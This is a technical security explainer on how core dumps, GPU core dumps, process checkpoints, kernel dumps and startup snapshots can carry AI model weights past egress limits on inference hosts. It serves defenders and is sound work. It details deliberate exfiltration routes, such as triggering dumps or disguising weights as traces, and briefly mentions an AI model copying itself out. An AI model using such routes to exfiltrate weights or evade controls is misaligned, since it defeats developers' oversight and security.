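# Crash Dumps, Memory Snapshots and Profiling Traces That Can Carry Model Weights off Inference Hosts

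## What are these files, and why do they leave the inference host?

When a program crashes, stalls or runs slowly, engineers need a record of what the machine was doing at the time. Operating systems, graphics drivers and machine-learning libraries can all write such records. A diagnostic file is any file made to investigate such a problem. Some list only events and timings. Others contain a copy of the program's memory, which may include passwords, encryption keys or customers' messages. On a server that runs an AI model, that memory also holds the model.

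### Weights and where they sit

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At two bytes each, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes.

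*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the policy research organisation RAND (2024), compares the cost of training a model with the cost of using a stolen one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of its calculations. The structure of the weights may reveal that architecture. The thief can also run the stolen copy without the developer's safeguards against misuse.

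An inference host is a server that holds a model's weights in memory and uses them to answer requests. The weights can be encrypted on disk, but the host needs them in readable form to compute an answer. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for large models. An ordinary host therefore reads the weights into CPU memory, the computer's general-purpose memory, and then copies them to the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the host serves the model. Sometimes a full or partial copy also stays in CPU memory, for instance when the GPUs have too little room.

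One data-centre GPU has between eighty and a few hundred gigabytes of memory, so a model of a terabyte or more must be split across several. vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling*, a guide to a widely used open-source program for running language models, recommends one GPU if the model fits, several GPUs in one machine if it does not, and several machines if one machine is too small. Its multi-machine example uses sixteen GPUs in two machines. Under the most common scheme, tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, according to Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation*. A copy of one GPU's memory therefore contains only part of the model, but copies from all sixteen can contain all of it. GPU memory also holds intermediate results from the conversations in progress, so a copy can expose users' data as well as the model.

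### The kinds of diagnostic file

| Diagnostic file | What it records | What an engineer wants to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Core dump | A program's CPU memory, which the operating system writes to a file when the program crashes | Which line of code failed, and on what data? |
| GPU core dump | The state of a GPU after a fault, by default including GPU memory, which the GPU driver writes to a file | Which GPU operation failed, and at which instruction? |
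| Process checkpoint | A full copy of a running program's memory, from which the program can later resume | Does the fault come back if the program restarts from exactly this state? |
| Allocation record | A list of memory blocks showing the size of each, when the program reserved it and which code asked for it, without the contents | Why did the host run out of memory? |
| Profiling trace | A timeline of the operations a program ran and how long each took | Where does the time go? |
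| Support bundle | An archive of logs, settings and other diagnostic files for an engineer or vendor | What would an outsider need in order to help? |

The names of these files can be misleading. PyTorch, a library many developers use to write models, calls a list of memory allocations a "memory snapshot", though the file doesn't contain a copy of the memory itself. A support bundle is as sensitive as whatever someone put into it. A "memory image" is a raw copy of memory contents, whatever tool made it. The term covers core dumps, process checkpoints, and GPU core dumps that include memory.

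### From the crash to the analyst

Engineers on the vLLM project hit a typical GPU fault with a model named GLM-4.5V. They had written a new kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, to encode the positions of words. The kernel relied on two dimensions of the model being equal. In GLM-4.5V they differ, so the kernel tried to access an address outside its memory. The error message instead pointed to the code that combines results from several GPUs.

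Such false leads are normal. The CPU queues work for the GPU without waiting for it to finish, so a failure shows up only later, during some unrelated step. The vLLM engineer Kaichao You calls the resulting error traces "basically always incorrect" in *CUDA Core Dump*. A GPU core dump avoids this problem because the driver records the GPU's state at the moment of the fault. With one, the team easily found the faulty kernel.

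When a kernel touches a bad address, the GPU hardware signals the driver, and by default the driver just marks the program's session on that GPU as unusable. It writes a core dump only if an engineer has already enabled core dumps. When they are enabled, according to *CUDA-GDB*, NVIDIA's manual for its GPU debugger, the driver collects the state of each processing unit on the GPU and then writes out GPU memory, unless the engineer has set options to skip the memory. The program can appear frozen while this happens. By default, the same setting also produces an ordinary core dump of CPU memory. The GPU file goes in the program's working directory, and the CPU file goes wherever the operating system puts its core dumps.

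Both places may be temporary. Inference programs often run in containers, packages that the system destroys when the program inside them fails, and the GPU core dump would be lost with the container. Kaichao You therefore advises engineers to save the file to a persistent directory. In a data centre, that directory is often on shared storage that other machines and staff can read. If so, the file leaves the inference host before anyone has looked at it and without anyone deciding to export it. The driver can also send the dump directly to another program, and NVIDIA gives compression as the example. If that program instead sent the data over the network, the dump would never be written to the host's disk.

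The file then goes to someone who can read it. A debugger needs supporting software. TotalView's *GPU Core Dump Support*, the instructions for a commercial debugger, requires a machine with NVIDIA's development kit installed. Operators have good reason to keep such tools off an inference host, since an intruder could exploit each extra program. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers who expect attacks by the most capable states, would require this precaution. It would confine every system with direct access to weights to a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that contains only the minimum of necessary software. The precaution is sensible, but it gives engineers one more reason to move the dump elsewhere.

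If the fault seems to lie in the driver, the compiler or the hardware, the last step is to contact the vendor's support desk. In a 2025 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Running compute-sanitizer with memcheck tool with command line*, a user whose core dumps kept failing at 75 to 80 per cent attached a short sample program and a status listing of the GPUs. Someone else ran the sample, could not reproduce the failure and suggested newer software. This exchange was harmless because nobody shared memory contents, but an engineer can send a sample program only if they can reproduce the fault in isolation. If they can't, the dump may be the best evidence available.

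A dump can also be taken from a program that has not crashed. Kaichao You's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* describes how to request one when a kernel hangs, meaning that it runs forever and the program stops responding. If the operator enabled the feature when the program started, the driver opens a channel on the host, and anyone with permission to write to that channel can make the driver produce a GPU core dump of the running program. In the worked example, the dump showed which line of code was looping.

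It is hard to judge how often this happens on hosts that serve real users. Kaichao You recommends against enabling GPU core dumps in production because the extra checks slow the GPU, and would enable them only once engineers can reproduce the error reliably. An operator who follows this advice will produce few dumps on production hosts. But rare faults give operators a reason to enable dumps in production, since a crash that hits one host in a thousand once a week will not recur on demand. Moving the investigation to a test machine does not remove the danger if that machine has loaded the same weights.

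### An awkward exception to the egress limit

A language model's inference host receives and returns text, which takes up little space. A host that produces ten thousand tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four bytes each, sends out roughly 3.5 gigabytes a day, while the model in its memory may take up a terabyte or more. Because of this difference, the operator can use an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a host or network in a given time. A well-chosen cap makes copying the weights very slow without affecting users.

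Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined upload limits in the essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Its author gave about a 25 per cent chance that the limits could, fairly cheaply, force a thief to break into the building, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Anthropic has since put a preliminary version into practice. Its *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, described limits on outbound traffic from the environments that hold its weights, and systems that can block suspicious flows. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap built into hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attempt. They say the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

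The condition is easy to meet for a single host, but the margin is thinner for a large provider as a whole. A participant in the online discussion *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of one frontier model, so a limit on total output would by itself delay a theft by about a day. Another replied that a thief using all of that capacity would have to make every customer's request fail for 24 hours, which somebody would surely notice. Among the specialists RAND interviewed, some thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it.

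Diagnostic files bear on the "normal work" half of that dispute. Redwood Research accepted that some traffic besides model output must pass, such as administrators' remote logins, and expected the total to be tiny. That is a fair assumption for logins, but a full GPU core dump of a large model runs to hundreds of gibibytes, according to Kaichao You. The host imagined here would take nearly three months to produce 300 gigabytes of text. The operator must raise the cap for the file, send it by another route or do without it. Thiergart and colleagues would use encrypted physical media for any transfer over the cap, which is safe but slow.

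Slowness matters because a fault on an inference host may leave users waiting. The engineer on call has a strong case for an immediate exception, and whoever has to approve it has little information to judge by. Weights in a memory image are long runs of unlabelled binary numbers. A person cannot recognise them by eye, and a filter that looks for passwords or card numbers will miss them because they don't match its patterns. At RAND's highest security level, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production problem. Few commercial services would accept that rule lightly. A more modest first step is to find out which files leave at all. Anthropic reported that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing the company to learn how data flowed out of its internal systems.

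### Accidental carriage and deliberate use

NIST, the American standards institute whose text Thiergart and colleagues build on, asks organisations to prevent both intentional and unintentional exfiltration. Either kind can happen through a diagnostic file, and the difference matters when choosing a defence.

In accidental carriage, the host is uncompromised and nobody who handles the file acts maliciously. An engineer switches on core dumps to catch a bug and leaves the memory options at their defaults, and the driver writes weights into a file that nobody thinks of as secret. As usually happens with debugging material, the file sits on shared storage, backup software copies it, a colleague downloads it, and someone may attach it to a support request. RAND observes that a large portion of insider risk comes from people who mean no harm, and that less secure copies of the weights can undermine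 an otherwise well-protected system. A forgotten dump is such a copy, and a thief who finds it can take the weights in it without breaking into the inference host.

An insider or an intruder who controls the host can deliberately exploit the export route. They can crash a program, or request a dump from a healthy one, and then rely on the usual procedure to carry the file past the egress limit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list memory dumps among the features that can circumvent the protected boundary around a model on a GPU. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, though their draft does not yet include measures specific to it.

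On an uncompromised host, setting the driver to skip GPU memory by default keeps the GPU core dump small and leaves out the weights in that memory. Kaichao You already recommends the options that do this, though to reduce file size rather than to keep the weights secret. An intruder who controls the host can change those options back, or pack weights into a file and label it a profiling trace. The operator therefore also needs checks and limits that the host cannot alter.

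## When does a crash dump contain model weights?

Whether a crash dump contains model weights depends on where the weights are stored at the time of the crash and which software writes the dump. Linux copies a program's CPU memory but not memory on a graphics card. The GPU maker's software copies all the memory it can reach on the card by default. A single crash can therefore produce one file with no weights and another full of them.

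### What Linux writes

When a program crashes, the kernel, the central part of the operating system, copies only some of the program's memory into the core dump. That memory is divided into mappings, which are ranges of addresses backed by either plain memory or a file. Linux man-pages' *core* (2026) lists the types of mapping that the kernel writes out.

Each running program has a number called coredump_filter that controls which types of memory mapping go into its crash dump. Each bit (binary digit) of the number switches one type on or off. The default is 0x33 (hexadecimal), which is 110011 in binary, so bits 0, 1, 4 and 5 are on, counting from 0 at the right.

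| Bit | Type of mapping | In the dump by default? | What an inference host might keep there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anonymous private | Yes | Weights that the program has read into ordinary memory |
| 1 | Anonymous shared | Yes | One CPU copy of the weights that several processes use |
| 2 | File-backed private | No | A memory-mapped weight file |
| 3 | File-backed shared | No | A memory-mapped weight file that several processes can change |
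| 4 | ELF headers | Yes, on kernels built with that option | Descriptions of the program's code files, without weights |
| 5 | Private huge pages | Yes | Large weight buffers |
| 6 | Shared huge pages | No | Large weight buffers that several processes use |
| 7 and 8 | DAX pages, private and shared | No | Files on persistent memory chips |

Anonymous memory is memory that a program allocates empty and then fills, with no file backing it. Huge pages are memory blocks much larger than the usual few kilobytes, and they reduce the kernel's bookkeeping when a program handles a lot of data.

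The default suits debugging because an engineer can usually get the contents of a mapped file from the file itself, whereas anonymous memory may exist nowhere else. But when a program copies a weight file into ordinary memory, the copy is anonymous memory, so Linux will write all of it to the dump even though an identical copy is on disk.

According to Linux man-pages, Linux never dumps memory-mapped device pages, the addresses through which a program reaches hardware, whatever the filter's value. The example given is a frame buffer, the memory where a graphics card keeps the picture for the screen.

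A given host may not be using the default filter. An administrator can change it when the machine starts, and a program inherits its filter from the process that launched it. If an engineer widens the filter in a launch script to debug one problem, every program the script starts gets the wider filter too. An operator can easily check a running server's value in a file under /proc.

### Where the weights sit in CPU memory

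A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. If the host keeps those weights only in GPU memory, an ordinary core dump contains none of them, though it may still hold other secrets.

Hosts that are short of GPU memory may offload part of the model, keeping some layers in CPU memory and copying them to the GPU when needed. Offloaded weights normally sit in anonymous memory, which core dumps include by default. If 40 of the model's 140 gigabytes are offloaded this way, the dump contains more than a quarter of the model.

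A crash dump is more likely to contain weights if the program crashes while loading the model than during normal running. Many programs read the weight file into a buffer in ordinary memory and then copy it to the GPU, and a crash in between puts whatever is in the buffer into the dump. That could be the whole model or one small piece, depending on how the program reads the file. When the program frees a very large buffer, it usually returns the memory to the operating system at once, but it may keep smaller buffers for reuse without erasing them, so fragments can turn up in a dump from a crash hours later. When Linux kills a program because the machine has run out of memory, which is a common failure during loading, it uses a signal that produces no core dump.

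A program can avoid the buffer by memory-mapping the weight file. Linux then makes the file's contents appear at a range of addresses and fetches each part from disk when the program first reads it. The dump leaves this mapping out by default because bits 2 and 3 are off. But if the program converts the weights to another number format or rearranges them, the results go into anonymous memory, which the dump includes by default. Once a program has written to a private file mapping, Linux also treats that mapping as anonymous when creating the dump and can write out all of it.

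The documentation does not make clear whether a crash dump includes pinned memory, which is CPU memory that the operating system will not move or swap to disk, so the GPU can copy from it directly. Linux man-pages do not mention it, and no bit in the filter corresponds to it. If a program pins memory it already has, that memory stays anonymous, so bit 0 should put it in the dump. If the program instead asks the GPU driver for pinned memory, the driver creates the mapping, and Linux will skip it if the driver labels it as device memory.

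The gap matters most for offloading. A transfer buffer may be small, but a program that offloads weights often keeps all of them in pinned memory to make copying faster. An operator can test whether a dump includes pinned memory by filling a pinned buffer with a recognisable pattern on a test machine, crashing the program and searching the dump for the pattern.

### Dumps that outlive the container

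A GPU core dump can be lost when its container is deleted, but the matching CPU core dump may survive. Linux can pass a core dump to a helper program instead of writing it to a file. According to the Linux man-pages, the helper runs with administrator rights and outside the crashed program's container. Systems that use systemd, the most common startup manager on Linux, often work this way. The helper usually compresses the dump and stores it in a directory on the host, where it remains after the container is deleted. Linux also ignores the program's limit on core dump size when it uses a helper.

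Debuggers can produce a core dump without a crash, using a command that pauses a running program, writes its memory to a file and lets it continue. The version in AMD's debugger can follow coredump_filter, and by default it leaves out memory that the program has marked as not for dumping. The person running the command can switch off both settings. The filter is therefore a reasonable guide to what a crash dump will contain, but it won't stop someone who can attach a debugger from dumping the memory it excludes.

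### What triggers a GPU core dump

Once an operator enables GPU core dumps on an NVIDIA card, several kinds of programming error will trigger one, including a bad address, an illegal instruction and a failed assertion (a check the programmer put in the code).

According to Kaichao You, the driver doesn't write a dump for hardware errors, such as an invalid access to another GPU's memory over NVLink, the link between GPUs. It also doesn't write one when a program requests more GPU memory than is free. Excluding these out-of-memory failures prevents many dumps, because a server that fills its GPUs with model and user data can easily run out of memory.

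NVIDIA leaves the feature off by default. Operators normally enable dumps through environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts, but NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* reference shows that code can also turn dumps on while the program runs. Any library that the server loads could do this. Environment variables take permanent precedence if they were set before the program first used the GPU, so explicitly setting the variable to "off" gives more protection than leaving it unset.

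Besides the driver's request channel, NVIDIA's debugger offers a way to get a dump of a healthy program. It can attach to a running program and save a GPU core dump on command, and NVIDIA does not list enabling dumps beforehand as a condition. Some Linux distributions allow only administrators to do this unless someone has relaxed a security setting, but that restriction does not stop an intruder who has administrator rights.

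Two configurations are more protective by default. On a GPU in confidential computing mode, which uses hardware to isolate the data being processed, NVIDIA supports core dumps only if the operator has selected a mode for developers. On a virtual GPU, a share of a physical card that the operator assigns to a virtual machine, core dumps require the operator to enable debugging first.

### How much of the model a GPU core dump holds

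By default, the dump file includes "all memory regions that it is able to access", according to NVIDIA's reference. Those regions include global memory, the GPU's main memory, where an inference program stores its weights. The sample log in NVIDIA's debugger manual shows the driver writing out 1,073,741,824 bytes (1 GiB) of global memory. When Kaichao You dumped a hung program with the options that leave out GPU memory, the corresponding log line showed zero bytes.

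A real inference host has far more memory to dump. Programs that run large models occupy almost all of the GPU memory, which is why Kaichao You puts a full dump at hundreds of gibibytes. The weights may be only part of that, and users' conversations usually take up most of the rest. If an 80-gigabyte GPU holds 35 gigabytes of weights, the dump can still approach 80 gigabytes, so a dump's size is a poor guide to how much of the model it contains.

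The number of GPUs whose memory ends up in one file depends on how the server divides its work among processes. An option in NVIDIA's reference restricts the dump to contexts (NVIDIA's term for programs' sessions on a GPU) that have hit a fault, which implies that the default dump also includes healthy ones. If one process runs all eight GPUs in a machine, a fault on one of them could therefore put all eight slices of the model into a single file. Many servers run a separate process for each GPU, in which case the first dump should contain only the failed process's slice.

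However, one crash can produce several dumps, each with a different slice of the model. Programs that spread a model over several GPUs often let each GPU read the others' memory directly. Kaichao You warns that when one process exits, its memory becomes invalid for the rest, and the next access to it is illegal. His concern is that the resulting errors distract from the real bug, but they can also trigger more dumps.

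One dump can also trigger others when several programs share a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS). According to NVIDIA, if one program triggers a dump, every other program on the same MPS server fails too, and each one with dumps enabled writes its own. On a host that serves two models this way, a bug in the program serving one model could expose the weights of both.

### The CPU dump that comes with it

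By default, NVIDIA's driver aborts the program after writing the GPU core dump. Linux treats the abort as an ordinary crash and writes a CPU core dump, subject to coredump_filter and other system settings. If some of the model's weights are offloaded to CPU memory, the two files together can contain both those weights and the ones on the GPU.

Kaichao You reports that in practice this second file contains little useful information and is hard to analyse. For an operator who offloads weights, a file that engineers barely use does not seem worth the large risk of a leak.

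NVIDIA's free debugger can open the GPU dump file on a machine with no GPU. An engineer or a thief who has the file can therefore read it on a laptop with enough disk space.

The vLLM developers advise keeping GPU core dumps out of production because enabling them slows the GPU, but this reason may be weakening. Part of the slowdown occurs because the GPU holds back groups of threads that are about to finish until it has checked whether they caused an error. NVIDIA's reference now lists an option that turns this behaviour off, though it lets some faulty threads finish undetected. With less slowdown, more operators may leave dumps on all the time, and those who want to keep them off in production will need to argue from secrecy instead.

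### How AMD's dumps differ

AMD's GPU core dumps contain the same kind of material. The AMD engineer Lancelot Six (2024), in *[AMDGPU][NFC] AMDGPUUsage.rst*, described the file format in the documentation for the compiler project LLVM. The specification requires a GPU core file to contain an image of GPU memory, whereas NVIDIA's format allows a dump with no GPU memory in it.

The bigger difference is how GPU dumps are turned on. AMD's debugger manual describes no separate setting for them. The AMD software uses the Linux limit on core dump size, so a GPU fault produces no dump if the limit is zero and produces one if it is "unlimited". An engineer who raises the limit to investigate a crash in CPU code therefore also turns on GPU dumps, perhaps without knowing it. Interactive sessions often start with a limit of zero, but systemd usually sets no limit for background services, so an inference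 server that runs as a background service could have GPU core dumps on from the start.

AMD's process after a GPU fault is much the same as NVIDIA's. AMD's software writes the GPU file to the program's working directory, then aborts the program so that Linux can write the CPU file. If the fault is in CPU code, only the CPU file appears. The GPU models that AMD labels gfx1100, gfx1101 and gfx1102 can't produce a GPU dump, but they belong to its consumer range, so this exception is of little help to a data centre.

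AMD's debugger requires a single file, so an engineer must use a tool to merge the CPU and GPU dumps before inspecting the crash. The merged file contains another copy of any weights in the original dumps, and it remains even if the originals are deleted.

AMD has also been making dumps easier to get. According to its debugger manual, the software cannot write a GPU core dump while a debugger is attached, but AMD's *ROCm Core SDK release notes* for version 10.0.0 announce that it now can.

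Anyone searching a file system for forgotten dumps will need several name patterns. NVIDIA's debugger manual gives a default name ending in ".nvcudmp", while its programming reference gives one beginning with "core.cuda". AMD's default names begin with "gpucore". An engineer can rename any of these files at any time.

### When the kernel itself crashes

A core dump records one program. If the kernel fails, the whole machine stops, and Linux usually relies on kdump instead. When the machine starts, it reserves some memory for a small second kernel. After a crash, the second kernel takes over and saves the memory that the failed kernel was using to disk or sends it to another machine. Some server distributions enable kdump at installation, and others leave it to the administrator.

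An unfiltered kernel dump contains all of the machine's CPU memory, including every program's anonymous memory and the page cache, where Linux keeps recently used parts of files to avoid reading them again. Linux leaves memory-mapped weight files out of a program's core dump, but an unfiltered kernel dump may contain much of a weight file because the data can remain in the page cache after the server loads its model.

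Most systems filter the dump with makedumpfile, which drops the types of memory page that the administrator has chosen. Each type has a number: 1 for pages full of zeros, 2 and 4 for two kinds of cache page, 8 for the data of ordinary programs and 16 for free pages. The administrator adds up the numbers of the types to drop. Red Hat and Ubuntu ship configurations that use 31, which drops all five types.

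At level 31 the filter should remove offloaded weights, cached weight files and fragments left in freed memory. It selects pages by type and can't recognise the weights themselves. Pinned memory supplied by the GPU driver may again be an exception, because pages that a driver reserves for itself can look like the kernel's own data, which the filter keeps. Lower levels remove fewer types of page, so they can leave weights in the dump, and a plain copy command used in place of makedumpfile removes nothing.

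On a conventional server, neither the filtered nor the unfiltered dump includes GPU memory. The GPU is a separate device, and kdump saves only what Linux counts as system memory.

### Machines with shared CPU and GPU memory

NVIDIA's Grace Hopper makes that boundary less clear. It joins a CPU and a GPU with a fast link that lets each use the other's memory, and a program can use the same addresses on both. In one common configuration, Linux lists the GPU's memory as an additional pool of system memory. Weights can then be physically on the GPU but outside the device pages that Linux always leaves out of a dump.

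Whether an ordinary core dump contains the weights should depend on how the program allocated the memory that holds them. Linux chooses what to dump by the type of mapping, regardless of which chip holds the data. If a program puts its weights in memory from a normal CPU allocation, the mapping is anonymous and private, so the dump should include the weights even if the system has since moved them to the GPU. PyTorch and most inference programs instead use NVIDIA's own call for reserving GPU memory. This doesn't create an ordinary anonymous mapping, so their weights probably stay out of the dump.

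A shared address space does not by itself allow a core dump to capture GPU memory. According to Six, GPU memory on AMD systems is already mapped into the program's address space, but the program usually can't read it there, so AMD's software has to save the contents separately.

Kernel dumps are the greater worry on Grace Hopper. If Linux counts GPU memory as system memory, kdump may try to save it. Level 31 should remove pages that belong to ordinary programs, but if the NVIDIA driver has reserved the pages on a program's behalf, the filter may treat them as kernel data and keep them, including any weights they hold. Newer drivers offer a mode in which the driver manages GPU memory itself instead of presenting it to Linux as system memory, which should again keep GPU memory out of kernel dumps. All of this is inferred from how Linux classifies memory, and the result could change with the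 driver version. Before relying on it, an operator should run the same pattern test as for pinned buffers, but with the pattern in GPU memory and a deliberate kernel crash.

| Dump type | Default state | Does it hold weights by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux core dump | Varies with the size limit and with whether a helper program collects dumps | Yes for weights in ordinary CPU memory, including offloaded ones. No for weights only on a separate GPU or in an unmodified memory-mapped file. Unsettled for pinned memory from the driver |
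| NVIDIA GPU core dump | Off | Yes |
| CPU core dump after an NVIDIA GPU fault | On once someone enables GPU core dumps | Same as a Linux core dump |
| AMD GPU core dump | Follows the limit on core dump size, so it may be on | Yes |
| Kernel crash dump, conventional server | Varies by distribution | Mostly no at filter level 31, though pinned memory from the driver may remain. Yes for any weights in CPU memory if unfiltered |
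| Linux core dump, Grace Hopper | Same as on other Linux systems | Probably yes for weights in normally allocated memory, even if they are on the GPU. Probably no for weights in memory from NVIDIA's own call |
| Kernel crash dump, Grace Hopper | Varies by distribution | Uncertain; depends on the driver's memory mode and the filter |

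## Do memory snapshots, profiling traces and support bundles contain weights?

Engineers also collect files from inference hosts that have not crashed. A PyTorch "memory snapshot" only records allocations, but *Memory Snapshots*, a guide from the cloud computing service Modal, uses the same term for a copy of the memory itself, which can include every weight on the GPU.

### PyTorch's allocation records

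A PyTorch memory snapshot describes how a program uses GPU memory, but none of its listed fields holds the numbers stored there. An engineer usually takes a snapshot after a host has run out of GPU memory, by switching on recording, running the program and saving the result as a file. PyTorch's *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023) lists the fields recorded for each block of memory: its address, its size, whether a tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's weights) occupies it, and the chain of function calls that reserved it. The file can also hold a history of each time the program reserved or freed memory.

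The record reveals some of the model's design. For example, a block of 134,217,728 bytes is the right size for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix of two-byte weights, and the function calls listed with it may identify the layer. An optional setting adds references to the model's original source code. A competitor might learn from this information but could not run the model with it.

Each event in an allocation record takes up several kilobytes, and PyTorch warns that the file can easily reach gigabytes after a long run. An egress limit tight enough to stop weights may therefore stop some of these records too. Recording adds only about two microseconds per event, and PyTorch suggests considering it for production jobs, so an operator may end up with many such files.

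The file format does not prevent deliberate misuse. PyTorch saves the record as a pickle, Python's general format for storing objects, which can also hold tensors. The current version also lets a program attach notes to a block, and those notes are saved in the file. A record that PyTorch made in the normal way contains no weights, but someone could put weights in a file that looks like one.

### How GPU memory gets into a process checkpoint

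A process checkpoint contains the memory itself. The usual tool on Linux is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), an open-source program that saves another program's memory, threads and open files so that it can later continue from the same instruction. CRIU can't manage a GPU by itself, so NVIDIA's driver first moves the GPU's memory to a place where CRIU can read it. A small utility called cuda-checkpoint starts the process, which has four steps according to NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU*:

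1. The driver blocks new calls that would change the state of the GPU.
2. The GPU finishes the work that the program has already submitted.
3. The driver copies the GPU memory into CPU memory that the driver manages.
4. The driver releases the GPU, so that the program no longer refers to any GPU hardware.

CRIU then writes the program's CPU memory, which now includes everything that was on the GPU, to a directory of files.

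NVIDIA demonstrates this with a program that keeps a counter in GPU memory and adds one whenever it receives a message. The counter starts at 100, so the first message returns 101. NVIDIA then checkpoints the program, which saves its state to files and ends the process. After the program is restored from those files, the next message returns 102. The files therefore contained the counter's value, and they would contain a model's weights in the same way.

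*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) combined the two tools so that CRIU captures CPU and GPU memory together. It has been part of CRIU since version 4.0. In tests, mostly on programs training language models, GPU memory made up 82 to 97 per cent of the checkpoint. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 GPU, the program was using 54 gigabytes of GPU memory and the checkpoint took 77 seconds. At two bytes each, the weights would account for 16 of those gigabytes. Most of the rest is data that training needs and an inference host doesn't keep.

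On AMD cards, CRIU gets the contents of GPU memory from the AMD driver and saves them directly in the checkpoint files.

NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* describes a shorter route that the driver now also offers, a "custom storage" option in which a second program gives the driver the first program's process ID. The driver then makes all of the first program's GPU memory available to the second program, which can copy it anywhere. The weights don't have to pass through CRIU or the first program's CPU memory. Deleting the cuda-checkpoint utility from a host doesn't remove this ability, because the function is in the driver.

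Large models that span several GPUs are still hard to checkpoint reliably. Stoyanov and colleagues could capture several GPUs in one machine, but not programs that use NCCL, the NVIDIA library that most programs use to communicate between GPUs when they split a large model. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers*, the manual for a newer tool, describes support for several GPUs in one machine as "highly experimental" with vLLM and support for several machines as work in progress. These limits apply to checkpoints from which a program can resume, but a thief only needs readable memory, which a checkpoint that fails to resume may still contain.

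### Containers and virtual machines

Many operators run inference programs under Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines. Since version 1.30, Kubernetes has by default accepted requests to checkpoint a single container. The software agent on the machine passes the request to the container software, which runs CRIU (Kubernetes, 2022). The resulting archive goes into a directory on the machine's disk. It typically contains all the memory of every process in the container, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API*.

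On that machine, only the administrator account should be able to read the archive. If someone transfers it to another system, whoever owns the archive there can read all of it. Such transfers are expected, since Kubernetes lists debugging on a different computer as a reason to make a checkpoint.

Whether the archive includes GPU memory depends on the host's setup. CRIU's add-on for NVIDIA cards switches itself off if it can't find cuda-checkpoint or an NVIDIA GPU, according to CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing*. Checkpointing a program that is using the GPU should then fail. An operator can check this on a test machine.

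In release 1.37, Kubernetes (2026) added an early version of a broader feature that checkpoints a whole pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit. The design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026), leaves GPU memory for a later proposal. The checkpoint file would still contain any weights in CPU memory. Ordinary users with the right permission can use the new feature to trigger a full copy of a program's memory, whereas the older feature needs administrator-level access to the machine.

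A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, and a snapshot of it may save its memory, its disk or both. The snapshot includes GPU memory only in some setups. If the virtual machine uses NVIDIA's system for sharing a card, suspending it saves its whole state to disk, including the GPU's, according to NVIDIA's *Suspend-Resume*. If the virtual machine has direct control of the card, VMware's software can't take a snapshot because it can't pause the card, according to Broadcom's *Creating Snapshot of vm using shared GPU fails with the error*. Google Cloud doesn't allow users to suspend a virtual machine that has a GPU attached or more than 208 gigabytes of memory.

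Hosts for large models usually control their GPUs directly, so virtual machine snapshots are probably a smaller risk for them than process checkpoints. However, a snapshot of the disk alone doesn't involve the GPU, and it copies any weight file or forgotten dump on that disk.

### Snapshots that make models start faster

Some services now copy GPU memory to storage as part of normal operation. An inference program can take several minutes to start because it has to load its weights, compile code for the GPU and run warm-up calculations, and the GPU does no useful work during that time. If the operator saves the program's memory once, right after start-up, further copies of the program can start from that file.

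Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* states that a snapshot includes model weights on the GPU. Google Cloud saves the snapshot in the customer's cloud storage. The program running in the Pod can trigger a snapshot when it is ready, and the customer can request one manually as often as they like.

Modal offers GPU snapshots as an early test feature and stores them on the same distributed file system that delivers software to its machines around the world. A snapshot only works on the kind of machine that made it, so Modal needs two or three for a program that asks for a particular GPU. It also makes new ones when its own software changes. Modal's older CPU snapshots can contain weights too, and Modal's guide recommends loading the weights into CPU memory before the snapshot and moving them to the GPU afterwards.

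NVIDIA's own version, Dynamo Snapshot, takes the snapshot after the inference program has loaded its weights but before it has served any users. The large area of GPU memory reserved for conversations is still empty, so the program releases it. The driver then copies the remaining GPU memory to CPU memory, and CRIU writes the result to shared storage, from which other machines can start the same program. Releasing the empty area reduced the file for one small model from about 190 GiB to about 6 GiB.

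A start-up snapshot is more useful to a thief than a GPU core dump, which mixes the weights with users' conversations. The snapshot contains no conversations, and a compatible machine can run the model directly from it.

NVIDIA has also tested a version that moves the weights to a separate file, so that the machine can load them faster. These are the sizes it published, in gibibytes:

| Model | Ordinary checkpoint | Checkpoint after the split | Separate weight file |
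|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 | 4.8 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 | 6.7 | 74 |

The split could improve security as well as speed, since an engineer could in principle investigate the small file without moving the large one. But it is not yet available for normal use. NVIDIA says the combination is off in ordinary deployments, so the checkpoints operators make today still contain the weights.

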